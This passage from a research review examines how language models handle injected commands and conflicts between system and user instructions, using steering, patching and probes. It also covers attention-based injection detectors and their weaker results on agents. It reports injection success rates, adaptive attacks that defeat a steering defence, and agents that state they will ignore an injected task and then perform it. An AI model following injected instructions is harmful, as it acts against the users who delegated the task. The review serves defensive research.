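The experiment doesn't show that only the perceived role changed. The vector contains every consistent effect that the declarations have on the command's tokens. Besides a change of speaker, it may carry a signal that a new message has begun, that the text is addressed to the assistant, or that the model should act on it. If a declaration also affects obedience directly, through the command's activations, the vector will include that effect too. The main objection to the instrumental-variable argument therefore applies here as well. The researchers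 also tested the vector on the same kind of page they took it from, and it may work less well for other commands.

An experimenter could narrow this down by splitting *v* into the part that lies along the probe's role directions and the part that doesn't, then steering with each separately. If only the role part raised success, the case for role confusion would be much stronger. The experimenter could also build the vector from neutral text that contains no request, placed in real user and tool tags. If that vector also made the agent obey, it would be harder to argue that *v* works by marking the text as an instruction.

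### Why this vector worked

The July researchers suspect that Mogford's steering failed partly because a probe's direction is good for predicting the role but not for changing behaviour. For example, suppose a change of role shifts one number in the activations by 3 and another by 1. Both numbers also vary independently for unrelated reasons, with variances of 9 and 0.1. The best linear classifier weights each number by its shift divided by its variance, which gives 0.33 and 10. Steering along those weights changes almost only the second number. If later layers respond to the first, the probe's score will change a lot while the behaviour barely changes.

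Russinovich prefers a difference between averages for the same reason, calling it "the direction the data actually moves". *Readable Before Actionable* also uses such differences for its edits, and uses the probe's weights only to read the role.

This explanation can't fully explain the results, however. Mogford's positive control was also a difference between two groups of activations, and it failed as well. But Russinovich steered gpt-oss-20b along a user-versus-tool axis taken from a role probe, and this changed how often ordinary injections succeeded. The results are easier to reconcile when we also compare the attacks.

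| Experiment | Model | Attack | Source of the direction | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mogford | gpt-oss-20b | Forged reasoning | Role probe | None visible |
| Mogford | gpt-oss-20b | Forged reasoning | Successful minus refused attacks | Little or none |
| July 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | Command in a web page | Same command, declared as user minus tool | Large, both ways |
| Russinovich | gpt-oss-20b | Command in tool output | Role probe | Changed |
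| Russinovich | Qwen3-30B | Command in tool output | Role probe | None at matched strength |

On gpt-oss-20b, steering worked for commands but failed for forged reasoning, regardless of where the steering direction came from. Five other people told the original team that steering had failed, and they too had tested only forged reasoning. It may fail there because reasoning style has many parts, such as clipped syntax and favourite phrases, and no single direction captures them all. Mogford's requests also differed in being openly harmful, so the model might refuse them no matter who seemed to be speaking.

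The Qwen3-30B result limits how far the July finding extends. In that model, an injected command's user score didn't predict whether the attack would succeed, and steering along the role axis didn't change the outcome. Steering did change the outcome along a different direction, which Russinovich built by comparing injections that the model followed with ones it resisted. Even in gpt-oss-20b, the injected text looked more like tool output than the legitimate text beside it in 96% of samples, although successful attacks had higher user scores than blocked ones at all 12 layers tested. So gpt-oss-20b doesn't need to take a command for a real user message before following it, and a modest shift toward the user role may be enough.

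### User-like commands and forged reasoning

It is largely settled that, for user-like commands in gpt-oss-20b, a user declaration changes something in the command's activations that makes the model obey. Steering can add or remove this change without altering the text. The perceived role is the most natural candidate for what changes, since the user score moves with it. Instruction status remains a serious alternative, and the Qwen3-30B result suggests that obedience may work differently in other models.

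Rewriting forged reasoning in ordinary prose makes it much less successful, so something about the wording matters, but nobody has yet shown that the wording works by making the model treat the forgery as its own reasoning. Charlescye accepts that a hidden common cause is harder to exclude here, because a rewrite changes so many things at once. A cleaner test would use the method that worked for commands, which is to keep the forged text fixed, vary only a short statement of whose reasoning it is, and build the steering vector from the difference. If such statements had little effect on the reasoning score, the experimenter would need a way to isolate style, and neither Mogford nor the July researchers found one.

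## Patching and steering studies of where the winning instruction is settled

Steering at one layer and one stretch of text, both chosen in advance, can make gpt-oss-20b follow a hidden command. This doesn't show at which layer and tokens whether the model follows a command is normally determined. Other researchers have looked for that point by making the same edit at one layer after another and recording which edits change the output.

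### The layer at which an instruction takes effect

Pola and Balasubramanian, in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used patching to study instructions that nothing in the prompt contradicts. One of their prompts lists two facts, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and asks for the value of "glyph". They ran the model on this prompt and on a copy that asks for "fruit". Then they copied the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the keyword's position, from the second run into the first. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answer changes to the other run's answer, here from "sigma" to "orange".

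In Llama-3.2 1B and 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, the flip rate was high in the early layers and fell to almost zero after a certain layer, called the onset. The researchers interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The data support a narrower interpretation, that information from the keyword has already moved to other tokens by then, so changing the keyword has almost no effect. Patching the last token of the prompt in the 8B model had no effect before the onset and a moderate effect after it, which shows that the information had reached that token. Two-step tasks, such as finding a value and giving its first letter, had their onset at about the same depth.

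One of Pola and Balasubramanian's controls is weak. They also patched tokens from the list of facts and got no flips. But the list is the same in both prompts and comes before the keyword, so its activations are identical in both runs and the patch changed nothing. Patching the words after the keyword would have been a real test.

### Early signs of an attack and late effects on the reply

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the ScopeIF team) applied the layer-by-layer method to conflicts between system and user instructions. The system text makes the model a customer service agent that answers only questions about one company's products, and the user tries to get it to drop that role. The researchers tested Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

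For each layer, they averaged the residual stream of the last prompt token over runs in which the model resisted an attack. They then reran the attacks that had succeeded, replaced the last token's state with this average, and let the model write its reply. The flip rate is the share of these successful attacks that the model then resisted. The table gives the flip rate for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers.

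| Layer | 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 3.6% | 7.1% | 15.5% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 88.1% |

Qwen3-14B reached 86% and Phi-3-mini 77% at their best layers. Across the five models, the best layer was between 63% and 91% of the way through the network, and no model showed a meaningful effect before the 44% point.

A linear classifier, by contrast, could tell attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer of Qwen3-4B. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model detects attacks in its early layers and acts on them in later ones. But the two curves measure different things, because the classifier detects whether an attack is present, while the patch tests whether the model will comply. The early signal also depends heavily on spelling. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking digits, a detector at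 layer 1 caught 13.3% of the attacks and one at layer 24 caught all of them.

The late rise in the flip rate also has a partly mechanical cause. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last token's final state. If the experimenter replaces the last token's state at layer 8, the remaining 28 layers can still draw on the attack, because the patch leaves the attack's own tokens unchanged. A low flip rate at layer 8 therefore shows only that the last token doesn't yet hold the outcome in a form that survives the later layers, and the model may already have settled something by then. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that most of the information that determines the outcome reaches layer 24 from earlier layers, because patching only layer 24's attention output flipped 21.4% of cases, as did patching only its feed-forward output.

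As in Mogford's tests, general damage could explain a drop in success, so the controls matter. The best control uses prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeys and sometimes resists under random sampling. Without a patch, the model resisted 57% of the time. At layer 24, patching in the average resisting state raised this to 93%, and patching in a resisting state from a run with matching content raised it to 87%. The average obeying state left it at 54%, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 15%. Neither general damage nor a difference in wording can explain this pattern.

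### Eight directions out of 2,560

Wen and colleagues then asked how much of the state the patch has to replace. They applied principal component analysis to obeying and resisting states, kept the first *k* directions, and moved the state towards the resisting average only within those:

*h*′ = *h* + *P*ₖ(*μ* − *h*)

Here *h* is the original state, *μ* is the resisting average and *P*ₖ is the projection onto the *k* directions. With *k* = 8, the flip rate in Qwen3-4B, whose states have 2,560 dimensions, was 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for the full patch. The rates were 80.2% and 87.7% in Qwen3-14B, and 72.5% and 81.3% in Qwen3-32B.

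In a variant that starts from the average obeying state, eight learned directions flipped 85.7% of cases, while eight random directions of matched strength flipped 38.1%, so some of the effect does not depend on which directions are used. Eight directions may also be enough partly because the method pushes every run towards the same average state. The result is good evidence that a few directions can change the outcome, but weaker evidence that the model itself uses only those few.

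### Indirect injections and agents

The late peak also appeared with other attacks, but its size varied. On varied attacks from two public collections, the patch flipped at most 12.2% of cases in Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.1% for a random vector. On two collections of more uniform attacks, the patch flipped 70% and 66% of cases, compared with 13% and 32%, respectively, for a random vector.

Patching failed on indirect injections, where the attack is inside retrieved material. Wen and colleagues built 600 prompts with an attack inside a simulated search result, and Qwen3-4B obeyed 150 of them. Patching in the average resisting state at the last layer flipped 43.3% of these, but a random vector of the same size flipped exactly as many. The researchers attribute this to averaging across prompts on 300 topics, which makes the difference between the resisting average and any single run mostly a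 difference of topic.

In a smaller test with 44 successful indirect attacks, they used the resisting average from direct attacks instead, and the flip rate at layer 24 was 95.5%. That rate is high, but they give no random-vector comparison for it. The patched model responded with refusals, so even when the patch blocked an attack, a user who had asked for a summary would not get one. The simulated search results were in the user's turn, so the experiment doesn't involve the tool role.

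Patching worked even less well in agents. In Mistral-7B, which carried out the attacker's action in 36 of 62 cases on one benchmark and 10 of 24 on another, patching did not beat a random vector at any layer. The effect also shrank to a peak of 21% when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token, the peak was 6%, compared with 4% for a random vector.

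One possible explanation is that these models settle which instruction wins over many tokens, so patching one token isn't enough to change the outcome. Russinovich's steering, which did work on a reasoning version of the same Qwen3-30B model, edited every token of the tool output at three layers. When the outcome is settled also depends on the attack. If an injection changed only an argument in a call the agent was going to make anyway, such as the recipient of an email, Russinovich's probes could not read the outcome at the tested points before the reply, but only as the model wrote the argument.

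### A probe for instruction status

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues studied whether a model registers that a command is to be carried out or only processed, which is closer to the problem with Priya's email. They put a command such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" after either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note", and wrote the command with or without quotation marks. They call the difference "source role", but it is a difference in instruction status, because every prompt is a user message and the role tag never changes.

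Each model received 1,440 prompts, covering 60 commands, six sets of paraphrases, two statuses and two formats. The probe read the residual stream at the last token before the reply. In the hardest test, the researchers reversed the link between status and format after training. For example, if only the material has quotation marks in training and only the instructions have them in the test, a probe that has learned to detect quotation marks will get the test prompts wrong. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using seven surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

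So format can't explain the result. Vocabulary is a more plausible explanation, because the surface features don't include the words themselves. Leaving one set of paraphrases out of training lowers that risk, and the scores held up (0.951 and 0.943). But every prompt in one class still leads the model to do a sum or a similar task, and every prompt in the other leads it to write a summary, so at the last token the probe may be detecting the upcoming task instead of the command's status. A cleaner test would change the status while keeping the correct reply the same.

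### Patching along one direction

Yu and colleagues next tested whether the model uses this information. They took the average state for commands to execute, subtracted the average for commands to summarise, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction *d*. They then copied only the part of another run's state that lies along *d*:

*h*′ = *h* + [*d* · (*h*ᴰ − *h*)] *d*

Here *h* is the state in the run that receives the patch and *h*ᴰ is the state in the donor run. For example, in two dimensions, let *d* = (0.6, 0.8), *h* = (1, 2) and *h*ᴰ = (6, 2). The difference between the states is (5, 0), and its dot product with *d* is 3. The patch adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which gives *h*′ = (2.8, 4.4). The new state has the donor's value of 5.2 along *d* instead of the original 2.2, and its component at right angles to *d* is unchanged. The opposite patch copies everything except the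 part along *d* and gives (4.2, −0.4).

The test used 100 pairs of requests, each made up of one for the weather and one for a sum, and the model had to name the right tool. The researchers patched the last token of the sum request with its counterpart from the weather request. The table shows how far each patch moved Qwen-2.5-7B's preference towards the weather tool, in logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities). The figures in brackets show how often the choice flipped.

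| Layer | Whole state | Only along *d* | Everything except *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.21 (0%) | 0.84 (0%) | 0.41 (0%) |
| 18 | 34.42 (100%) | 28.51 (82%) | 5.23 (4%) |
| 20 | 41.05 (100%) | 33.26 (96%) | 6.81 (6%) |
| 22 | 47.11 (100%) | 38.64 (98%) | 7.52 (7%) |

Instruction status was readable before layer 18, but patches along *d* had a strong effect only from layer 18 on, which gives the paper its title. This gap may have little to do with instruction status. At layer 16, even patching the whole state hardly changed the preference, so nothing at the last token controlled the choice of tool at that depth. If the information that determines the choice reaches the last token only late, that would explain the results for both *d* patches and whole-state patches. The jump was also less abrupt in a harder task with six tools, where whole-state patches flipped 25.6% of choices at layer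 16, 68.2% at layer 18 and 95.4% at layer 20.

### Why would a role direction change the tool?

At layer 18, patching only along *d* produced 83% of the shift that patching the whole state produced. This suggests that *d* encodes more than whether to obey. Both requests in each pair are orders from the user, so if *d* encoded only whether to obey, they would have about the same value along it, and copying that value across would change little.

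One possible cause is an illusion that Makelov, Lange and colleagues described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose one number in the state is 0 for the sum and 2 for the weather but affects nothing later. A second number is 0 for both but would change the output if it moved. Patching along the diagonal between them adds 1 to each number, and the change in the second alters the output through a pathway that neither request uses. Copying the whole state would leave the second number at 0 and have no effect.

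That contrast suggests comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that in the original study's GPT-2 small example, the misleading direction reduced the model's preference by 46.7%, while patching the whole component increased it by 8%. In the tool experiment, however, the whole-state patch had a larger effect than either partial patch, and the two partial effects nearly add up to it (28.51 + 5.23 = 33.74, against 34.42). The model therefore seems to use the difference between the weather and sum requests along *d*.

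More likely, *d* contains more than instruction status. It comes from a contrast between doing a task and summarising it, so it may partly record which operation comes next. If many of the 60 commands were calculations, like the published example, the direction would also separate sums from other tasks. Yu and colleagues say that the test shows sensitivity along the direction and does not contrast role alone. To isolate instruction status, an experimenter could patch between "execute" and "summarise" versions of the same command, which would keep the named tool fixed.

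### Position, length and channel in agent runs

On simple test prompts, pushing Qwen-2.5-7B away from the instruction side of *d* lowered attack success from 46% to 26%. On the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, where injected text reaches an agent through workplace messages, the same direction lowered it only from 34.6% to 33.8%. Yu and colleagues got a clear reduction on these tasks, to 21.2%, only with a direction fitted to the outcome (runs in which an injection hijacked the agent minus runs in which the agent resisted).

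The edit acts only when the state goes further along the direction than it does on harmless prompts:

*h*′ = *h* − *λ* · max(0, *h* · *d* − *m*) · *d*

Here *m* is the average value on harmless prompts and *λ* is the strength. The agent experiments used *λ* = 32, so a state that was 1 above the harmless average ended up 31 below it. A change this large could work even if small movements along the direction had no effect.

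The push had to be in the right place. The researchers applied it to different tokens in the same 96 runs, with these attack success rates:

| Edited tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token | 83.3% | 82.3% |

Editing the injected text worked about as well as editing the last token, so the outcome still depends on how the model represents the injected words, even fairly deep in the network. This agrees with the July steering experiment, which changed a command's own activations.

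With a single-token edit at layer 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B, attacks succeeded in 25.0% of one-step runs but 84.1% of runs with three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output at that layer lowered the average success rate over all runs from 54.2% to 32.3%. In a long run, the model may pick up the injected instruction again from tokens the edit missed.

The steering direction that reduced attacks also varied by channel. A direction learned from simple tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks in Slack messages or in the agent's long-term memory. A direction learned from memory attacks cut the success rate of those attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%. Instruction status could still be decoded across channels, with an AUROC of 0.958 after the researchers removed the information that identified the channel.

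The edit did not stop attackers who adapted to it. On Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it. The edit was also less effective against attacks that concealed their meaning. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of plain attacks from 85.1% to 8.5%, but the rate for concealed attacks fell only from 74.2% to 62.1%.

### Forty-one conflicts between system and user

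Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied open conflicts between instructions rather than hidden commands. Their benchmark has 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as JSON against plain English, and a program checks which one the reply follows. The benchmark puts each instruction of a pair in the system text in turn. When only one instruction was present, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. In conflicts, the share of replies that followed the system text varied by model, from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%.

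The researchers also put both instructions in a single user message, to separate the effect of the role from a preference for one instruction. They measured the role's effect as the rate at which a model followed an instruction in the system text minus the rate at which it followed the same instruction in the single user message.

| Effect of the system role | Models |
|---|---|
| Instruction gains priority | Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) |
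| Little change | Gemma-3-27B (+0.02), Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) |
| Instruction loses priority | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29) |

The result for Gemma-3-27B is probably due to its chat template, which has no system role and adds the system text to the user's message. The Llama models behave as if the system role lowered an instruction's priority.

Even so, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last prompt token predicted which side would win with 0.97 balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes). Chance is 0.5. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also compare the probe with a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which instruction was in the system text. That classifier reached 0.80. Probes also beat this kind of baseline in Qwen2.5-7B (0.95 against 0.75) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93 against 0.77).

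The baseline is still too weak, though. If a model always writes bullet points instead of numbered lists, no matter who asks for which, the conflict and the placement together are enough to predict every winner. The baseline can't capture this because it gives the conflict and the placement separate weights, and the placement weight is the same for all 41 conflicts. A lookup table with an entry for each combination of conflict and placement would be a fairer comparison and would probably narrow the gap.

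The probes also generalise poorly. When the researchers trained a probe on some categories of conflict and tested it on others, accuracy averaged 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category. This is hard to reconcile with a single signal for "the system wins", and fits better with probes that detect which kind of reply the model is about to write.

### Steering towards the system's instruction

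The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts. They trained a probe for each conflict, averaged the four probe directions and added the average at layer 12. Among replies that were not broken text or refusals, the share that followed the system text rose from 0.132 to 0.530. At a lower strength, the average direction reached 0.395, while none of the four individual directions exceeded 0.26. The direction that best separated the outcomes reached only 0.156.

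The vector seems to combine some priority for the system text with a preference for certain kinds of reply, which complicates the idea that it restores the system's authority. When the system text asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, the steered model followed the system text in 85% of usable replies. When the requests swapped places, compliance with the system text stayed near its floor, so steering favoured plain English regardless of who asked for it. The tense conflict showed the same one-sided pattern, but in the conflicts over list style and the opening word, compliance improved whichever instruction was in the system text. The program that checked the replies also counted some failures as successes. In one reply, the model avoided the past tense by using the future, and the program counted it as present tense.

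Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had encountered a similar problem with the same model. Zeng built 120,000 prompts with conflicting constraints. In some, the system text and the user disagreed. In others, both constraints were in the user's message, but one had more social backing, for example from a chief executive rather than an intern, or from a majority rather than a minority. Probes could identify the winning constraint from about layer 10, with an AUROC above 0.89. But the directions for system conflicts had almost nothing in common with those for social conflicts, so the model doesn't appear to use a single general representation of who outranks whom.

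Zeng also measured how much each constraint's tokens contributed, through attention, to the first word of the reply. The system's constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's constraint outweighed the minority's in 71.0%. To transfer this advantage, Zeng subtracted the average state in system conflicts from the average in majority conflicts and steered with the difference. The vector pushed the model towards a style of reply, regardless of which role had asked for it. In one test, the system text required at least ten uses of the word "like", and the steered model wrote it 20 times. When the demands were swapped, so that the system text required fewer than two, the steered model wrote it 339 times. Random vectors also changed the length of replies in some tests.

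A later method, from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), does not require finding an authority direction. It identifies the attention heads through which the user's constraint contributes more than the system's. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of the system's constraint by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. On *Control Illusion* conflicts, this raised compliance with the system text from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5-7B.

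This works for either role because the software, not the model, supplies the boundaries of each constraint and specifies which should win. The experiment also doesn't show where the decision is made, since editing all heads instead of the selected ones gave slightly higher compliance in Llama-3.1-8B (83.9%), though it also made more replies collapse into repetition. It does show that the losing instruction is still available to the model, because turning up that instruction's contribution is enough to make it win.

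### The tag, the status and the outcome

Ye and colleagues argue that role boundaries break down inside the model because style outweighs the tags. The studies above don't necessarily contradict this. Their probes identify instruction status with an AUROC above 0.9 and the winner of a conflict with 0.97 accuracy, but they don't test for the tag. The table shows what separates the two classes in each case.

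| Study | What the probe predicts | Do the role tags differ between classes? |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The tag around neutral text | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Whether an attack is present | No |
| Yu and colleagues, status test | Whether to execute or summarise a command | No |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Whether the system or the user will win | No |

A model could lose track of the tag and still pass the other tests. If the user writes "Summarise this email", the request alone marks Priya's line as material. And a probe can predict which instruction will win even if the model chose it for its style, position or bullet points. These results therefore don't refute the claim about tags, but they do count against any broader claim that a model can't tell instructions from material, at least when the user's words make the difference plain.

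*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task into identifying the instructions, resolving conflicts between them and producing a reply that fits. A probe on the last token does little to separate these steps, because the model may have already completed the first two by then. The crow question leaves the same ambiguity, since a model that follows Priya's line may have misidentified its source, or may have identified it correctly and followed the line anyway.

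A signal that can be read from a model's activations may still have little effect on its behavior. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) could identify the type of system prompt at every layer in 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Compared with using no system prompt, prompts that assigned a persona substantially changed the overall pattern of activations in about half of the layers, while safety prompts did so in only 7%. That measure can miss a small change with a large effect, so it doesn't prove that safety prompts are weak. *RealControlBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence. In Qwen3-8B, a probe on the median attention head classified instruction-following examples with 100% accuracy, but steering the model through heads chosen by probe accuracy worked poorly.

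None of these studies measures the tag, the status and the outcome on the same prompts. An experimenter could do so by placing the same user-like command in user and tool turns, and varying whether the user's request authorises the command or asks for a summary of it. The experimenter would then read the activations at the command and at the last token. If the tag was still readable at the command when the model obeyed it without authorisation, the fault would lie in how the model uses the tag. If the tag had disappeared, later layers could not read it from that position.

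## Attention measures and detectors of injected instructions

Patching and steering change a run to see what happens, but a detector of prompt injection has to classify an unmodified run, preferably before the model acts. One signal it can use is attention from the last token before the reply. If that token attends mostly to the user's request for a summary, the model is probably about to summarise. If it attends mostly to Priya's line about the figures, the model may be about to send them.

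### What attention weights leave out

Suppose the last token in some head gives 0.2 of its attention to the user's request, 0.7 to Priya's email and 0.1 to the tokens of the chat template. The model has to attend to the email to summarise it, so the high weight doesn't mean it will follow instructions in the email.

An attention weight also doesn't show what the head passes on, because the value vector it multiplies may matter more. If one token gets a weight of 0.8 but its value would raise the score of a reply by only 0.1, it contributes 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 whose value would raise the score by 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much. A token in the email may also carry information about the request that it picked up in an earlier layer.

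Attention to an injection may help the model reject it. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes a defence with learned gates that adjust how strongly each head attends from trusted to untrusted text. Most heads shifted away from the untrusted text, but a minority shifted towards it, and these seem to help detect injections.

Attention weights show which text a head reads from, but only an intervention can show that this affects the model's output. The earlier experiment by Zeng, Lee and colleagues was such an intervention. Scaling an instruction's value vectors in chosen heads changed which instruction the model followed.

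### Heads that read the instruction

Instruction training appears to change which tokens some attention heads attend to. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters before and after this training. They gave both versions the same prompt, copied one part at a time from the trained version into the base version, and measured how far the base model's internal state moved towards the state the instruction normally produces. They did this separately for activations and weights.

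Copying activations identified a set of heads in the middle layers. In the main example, which asks for a reply entirely in English capitals, these heads attended much more to the instruction's tokens than the same heads in the base model or random heads in the trained model. Switching off a few of them sharply reduced performance. But restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of the behaviour, while restoring certain neurons in the early feed-forward layers recovered much more.

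Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads route the instruction and the early neurons help to form it. Part of this contrast could come from the method, because the researchers copied all of a neuron's weights but only the query and output weights of a head. The heads attend to instructions more than to other text, but because the prompts contained no competing instruction, the experiment can't show whether they would attend to the user's instruction more than to an injected one.

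### How Attention Tracker works

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, built a detector on the idea that an injection draws attention away from the original instruction, which they call the distraction effect. Only some heads show the effect clearly, so the method first has to find them:

1. Have GPT-4 write 30 ordinary sentences. Pair each with a simple instruction to say a certain word.
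2. Make an attacked copy of each sentence by adding a basic command to ignore the instruction and say something else.
3. Run the model on all 60 prompts. For each head, add up the attention that the last token gives to the instruction.
4. Compute the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of these sums, separately for the normal prompts (N) and the attacked ones (A).
5. Keep the head if (*μ*ₙ − *kσ*ₙ) − (*μ*ₐ + *kσ*ₐ) > 0, with *k* = 4.

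The criterion keeps a head only if the two groups remain apart after both means move four standard deviations towards each other. Here is how it would treat four invented heads:

| Head | Normal: mean (SD) | Attacked: mean (SD) | Criterion | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.03) | 0.44 − 0.32 = 0.12 | Yes |
| B | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.25 (0.05) | 0.18 − 0.45 = −0.27 | No |
| C | 0.70 (0.02) | 0.40 (0.03) | 0.62 − 0.52 = 0.10 | Yes |
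| D | 0.30 (0.02) | 0.60 (0.02) | 0.22 − 0.68 = −0.46 | No |

Head B varies too much. Head D separates the groups well, but its attention to the instruction rises under attack, and only heads whose attention to the instruction falls meet the criterion.

To test a new prompt, the method averages the attention to the instruction over the heads it kept. It flags the prompt if this average, called the focus score, falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If heads A and C give the instruction 0.58 and 0.68 of their attention on a clean email, the focus score is 0.63 and the email passes. If they give it 0.25 and 0.45 on another email, the score is 0.35 and the method flags that email. The model computes the attention weights anyway, so the detector needs no extra run of the model.

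On two collections of single-turn attacks, the method reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The choice of heads mattered a good deal. With Llama-3-8B, averaging over all heads gave an AUROC of 0.821 on one collection, while setting *k* = 4, which kept about 0.3% of the heads (roughly three), gave 0.986. Hung and colleagues found that more successful kinds of attack drew more attention away from the instruction.

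### The same detector on agents

These results date from 2024 and come from short, flat prompts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, October 2026), sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer, tested the method on agents. Kawasaki and Lee used the same five models and selected attention heads using the same kind of synthetic prompts. They computed the focus score as the original public code does, dividing the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and data.

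| Test | Kind of prompt | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | Single-turn attacks | 0.97 |
| LLMail-Inject | Emails to a simulated assistant | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | Tool results | 0.72 |
| AgentDojo | Tool results in multi-step tasks | 0.57 |

The AgentDojo average is close to chance, but results for individual models range from 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma-2-9B. The average is based on only 51 examples, from the banking and Slack tasks. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of clean and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped. The AgentDojo prompts were much longer than those in deepset, and Kawasaki and Lee suspect that long, structured tool results violate the assumption behind the focus score.

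Choosing the heads from AgentDojo examples instead of synthetic ones raised the average only to 0.62. One reason may be that the criterion discards heads like D. In Qwen2-1.5B, attention to the instruction rose under attack in 41.7% of heads on AgentDojo. The researchers therefore tried a classifier that uses every head and allows either sign:

weight of a head = (mean under attack − mean on clean prompts) / (sum of the two variances)

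If we ignore a small correction that keeps the weights stable, head A above would get a weight of −160 and head D would get 375, the largest of the four. Trained and tested on AgentDojo, this classifier averaged 0.94 (95% interval about 0.84 to 1). When trained on any of the other collections, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. Attention therefore carries a signal in agents, but the useful heads and the direction of the change differ from those in short prompts.

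### A probe for exposure to an injection

Other detectors read the residual stream instead of attention. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contains an injection. They call this condition exposure and label it the same way whether or not the agent obeys the injection. The probes read the residual stream at a token just after the role tag that opens the assistant's turn, before the model writes anything.

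The researchers ran eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3, on AgentDojo. They trained each probe on eight combinations of task suite, attack and system prompt, and tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The researchers used the test results to pick the best layer for each model, so the probes' AUROCs are slightly too high.

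Models with a strong probe signal still followed some injections. A probe on Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.976, yet the model did what the attacker wanted in 24.1% of the runs in which an injection reached it. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, did so in only 0.4%. When the researchers rewrote injections until they succeeded against Qwen3-8B, the unchanged probe still scored 0.999.

To see where the process failed, Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had met an injection and the probe had detected it. GPT-5.4 then read the model's written reasoning and its next action:

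| What the model did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the risk but did not respond defensively | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not discuss the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

In this sample, recognising the risk without acting on it was more common than missing it. The turns came from two of the hardest settings and from the most vulnerable of the eight models, so the shares won't hold for models in general. A turn without a defence doesn't always lead to a successful attack. The reported precision and recall for the third category imply that about 29% of the other turns belonged to runs in which the attack eventually failed.

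A follow-up experiment supports the idea that a model can recognize an injected instruction and still follow it. When the probe flagged an injection, the software started the model's reasoning with a short reminder not to carry out tasks from tool results. This cut the attack success rate on difficult AgentDojo tasks from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B, and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Adding the reminder at every turn worked about as well against attacks (3.6% for Qwen3-8B), but it lowered the success rate on clean tasks from 65.6% to 54.3%, compared with 69.1% when the probe decided when to add it. The reminder therefore blocks the attacks, and the probe mainly keeps it out of harmless turns. In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that it must ignore the injected task and then carried it out.

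The probe may be detecting the presence of an instruction rather than a sense of danger. Versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B without instruction training gave AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945, so the signal exists before a model learns to behave as an assistant. The researchers also asked each model about 128 possible descriptions of its situation and ranked them by how well the answers matched the probe's scores. The plain statement that a prompt-injection risk was present never ranked first. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond.

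### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

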